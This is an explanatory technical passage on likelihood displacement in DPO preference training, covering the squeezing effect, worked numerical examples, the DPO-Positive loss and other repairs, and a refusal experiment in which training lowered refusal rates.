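The safety experiment used Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests. For each prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests, the model wrote two answers, and a judge model preferred refusals to compliance. If both answers were of the same type, the reward model PairRM chose between them. Razin and colleagues then trained the models with DPO on these pairs to make them refuse more often. The refusal rates on the training prompts fell instead:

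| | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

Refusal rates on the test prompts dropped by similar amounts. In more than 70 per cent of the pairs, both answers were refusals, so training lowered the probability of one refusal to favour another. PairRM's choices between refusals don't explain the result, because picking the preferred refusal at random had much the same effect.

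Razin and colleagues note that in these experiments the preferred response often had a higher probability than the dispreferred one, even as displacement occurred. A model can therefore rank one refusal above another and still comply with the request. They don't claim that this always happens, and they acknowledge that DPO has worked well for general instruction following.

### The squeezing effect

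In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) propose another mechanism, which they call the squeezing effect. When training lowers the probability of an unlikely token, most of the freed probability goes to the token that was already the most likely. Other tokens can lose probability too, even though the training data doesn't penalise them.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose four tokens have the probabilities in the first column below and gradient descent adjusts their scores directly with a step of size 1. Lowering D alone raises every other token's score by its own probability, so A gains 0.9 and B only 0.07:

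| Token | Before | After lowering D alone | After raising B and lowering D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the most likely | 90% | 95.7% | 80.8% |
| B, the preferred answer | 7% | 3.2% | 17.1% |
| C | 2% | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| D, the rejected answer | 1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

D lost less than one percentage point, but B lost nearly four. However, DPO raises B while it lowers D, and the last column shows that the two updates together make B more likely.

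Razin and colleagues use this fact to argue that squeezing can't fully explain displacement. They prove that the preferred answer never loses probability if training uses one pair of single-token answers and keeps the prompt's hidden vector fixed. Ren and Sutherland consider the two accounts compatible and say that squeezing becomes more complicated with longer text. The cancellation no longer holds in longer text because the model predicts the two answers' tokens in different contexts once the answers diverge. Both mechanisms may well operate in practice.

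To look for squeezing in language models, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen models on 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's dialogues or UltraFeedback. They tracked the probabilities of the two answers, of ChatGPT's paraphrases and of several other texts, all of which fell during DPO. At each position in the preferred answer, they also recorded the log-probability of the most likely next token. The total rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs, which shows that the model's predictions became much more concentrated. These tokens do not form an answer that the model would write, since each one follows the preferred text and not the model's own previous choice.

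Later studies find the effect outside DPO. *SPS* (2026) describes it in GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several sampled answers to each prompt, and links it to less varied output. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) also extends the analysis to GRPO.

*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) argues that lowering a rejected answer's probability does harm mainly when that answer is already extremely unlikely. DPO's gradient weight doesn't account for this, because it depends on the reward margin. If both answers have a log-probability of −300 under the policy and the reference model, the margin is zero and the pair gets the same weight as at the start of training. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) similarly attributes the problem to poorly controlled gradients from rejected answers that are too easy, and concludes that it isn't inherent to preference optimisation.

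### Repairs

Pal and colleagues (2024), in *Smaug*, add a penalty that applies only when the preferred completion falls below its reference probability. If $F$ is the size of that fall in log-probability, or zero if there is none, the loss of their method, DPO-Positive, is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(m+c-\kappa F)\big),$$

where κ sets the strength of the penalty. For the policy that lowered both completions, $m+c=35$ and $F=20$. With κ = 5 and β = 0.1, its loss is 6.5 instead of 0.030.

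This loss is never lower than the DPO loss, so any threshold that guarantees a correct order under DPO also guarantees it here. A loss below log 2 also limits the fall in the preferred completion to less than $(m+c)/\kappa$, but that completion can still fall if the rejected one falls more than $1+\kappa$ times as far.

A simpler repair is the added fine-tuning term for $y_w$, which barely changed ranking accuracy in Yuan and colleagues' runs. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues found that this term prevented the drop. Refusal rates rose more, however, when they trained on only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. Keeping up to 15 per cent worked about as well, but the drop returned when they kept more. Training on a set of answers from many different models also avoided the problem. Filtering by CHES score has the serious drawback of discarding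 at least 85 per cent of the data, and they did not test whether it helps with general instruction following.

Ren and Sutherland instead fine-tune the model on both the preferred and the rejected answers before DPO, so that the rejected answers are no longer so unlikely when training starts to lower them. These are the win rates against a model that had the usual fine-tuning:

| Epochs of DPO | Judged by ChatGPT | Judged by Claude |
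|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

Both judges prefer the new method after DPO, but they disagree by up to 14 points about how much better it is. The method may also make ranking harder, because fine-tuning on rejected answers makes them more likely under the reference model, which tends to increase $c$ and lower the loss needed to rank the answers correctly.

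This explanation doesn't fully account for the refusal experiment. The models there had generated both answers themselves, so the rejected answers were not very unlikely under those models, yet displacement still occurred. Using the policy's own samples doesn't prevent displacement if the two answers are too similar.

Several newer methods change the gradient or the objective. *Gradient-Gated DPO* weakens updates to rejected answers once they become very unlikely, and *MaPPO* (2025) uses prior knowledge to reduce how strongly training lowers their probability. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* replaces the KL divergence in the objective. *ACPO* treats the two answers asymmetrically and reports a gain of about 8.5 in the preferred answer's reward, roughly twice that of DPO-Shift, another fix.

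### When a fall is expected or harmless

Some fall follows from the mathematics. *MaPPO* summarises an argument from *From $r$ to $Q^*$*, a 2024 paper by Rafailov and others, that DPO inevitably makes chosen responses less likely. For text sampled from the reference model,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\le 0.$$

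Any change to the policy therefore lowers the average log-probability of the reference model's own text. The same is true of the preferred completions if developers fine-tuned the reference model on them until it reproduced their distribution. A KL divergence of 20 would then mean that their log-probability falls by 20 on average, as in the numerical example. Without that assumption, "inevitably" is too strong, because the average log-probability of the preferred completions can rise if that of the rejected ones falls further.

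The ideal policy may also make a preferred completion less likely, because the completion beat only one rival and the model may be able to write much better answers. Suppose that β = 1, and that half of the reference model's answers have a reward of 2 and half a reward of 0. The ideal policy multiplies the probability of an answer with reward $r$ by $e^r/Z$, where $Z=(e^2+1)/2=4.19$. A rare answer with a reward of 1 beats a rival with a reward of 0, but its own probability still falls by 35 per cent. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) similarly finds that DPO makes a response more likely when its true chance of winning exceeds the chance implied by the model. A single win doesn't establish that it does.

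For long answers, the probability that $y_w$ loses is negligible. A completion with a log-probability of −100 has practically no chance of being sampled, so a fall to −120 makes no visible difference. The quality of the generated text depends on the total probability of all good answers. If that total rises from 60 to 80 per cent, the fall in the probability of $y_w$ is harmless, but if it drops to 20 per cent, the training has failed. The DPO loss and the log-probability of $y_w$ can be identical in both cases.

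Displacement is more likely to do harm when a prompt has few acceptable answers. There are many good ways to advise someone on choosing a VPN, so probability that leaves one good reply may well go to another. Razin and colleagues point out that only a few responses to a mathematics problem are correct, so almost any displacement is harmful. They suggest this may explain earlier reports that DPO lowers scores on mathematics and reasoning tests.

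Tracking the probability of paraphrases of $y_w$ gives a partial check. If it rises while the probability of $y_w$ falls, the lost probability has probably moved to answers with similar meaning. In Ren and Sutherland's runs, the probability of ChatGPT's paraphrases fell faster than that of the preferred answers, which counts against this harmless explanation, although other good answers could still have gained. A direct test is to sample answers before and after training and compare how many are correct, safe or helpful. In the refusal experiment, this comparison revealed the harm even though the DPO loss had fallen.
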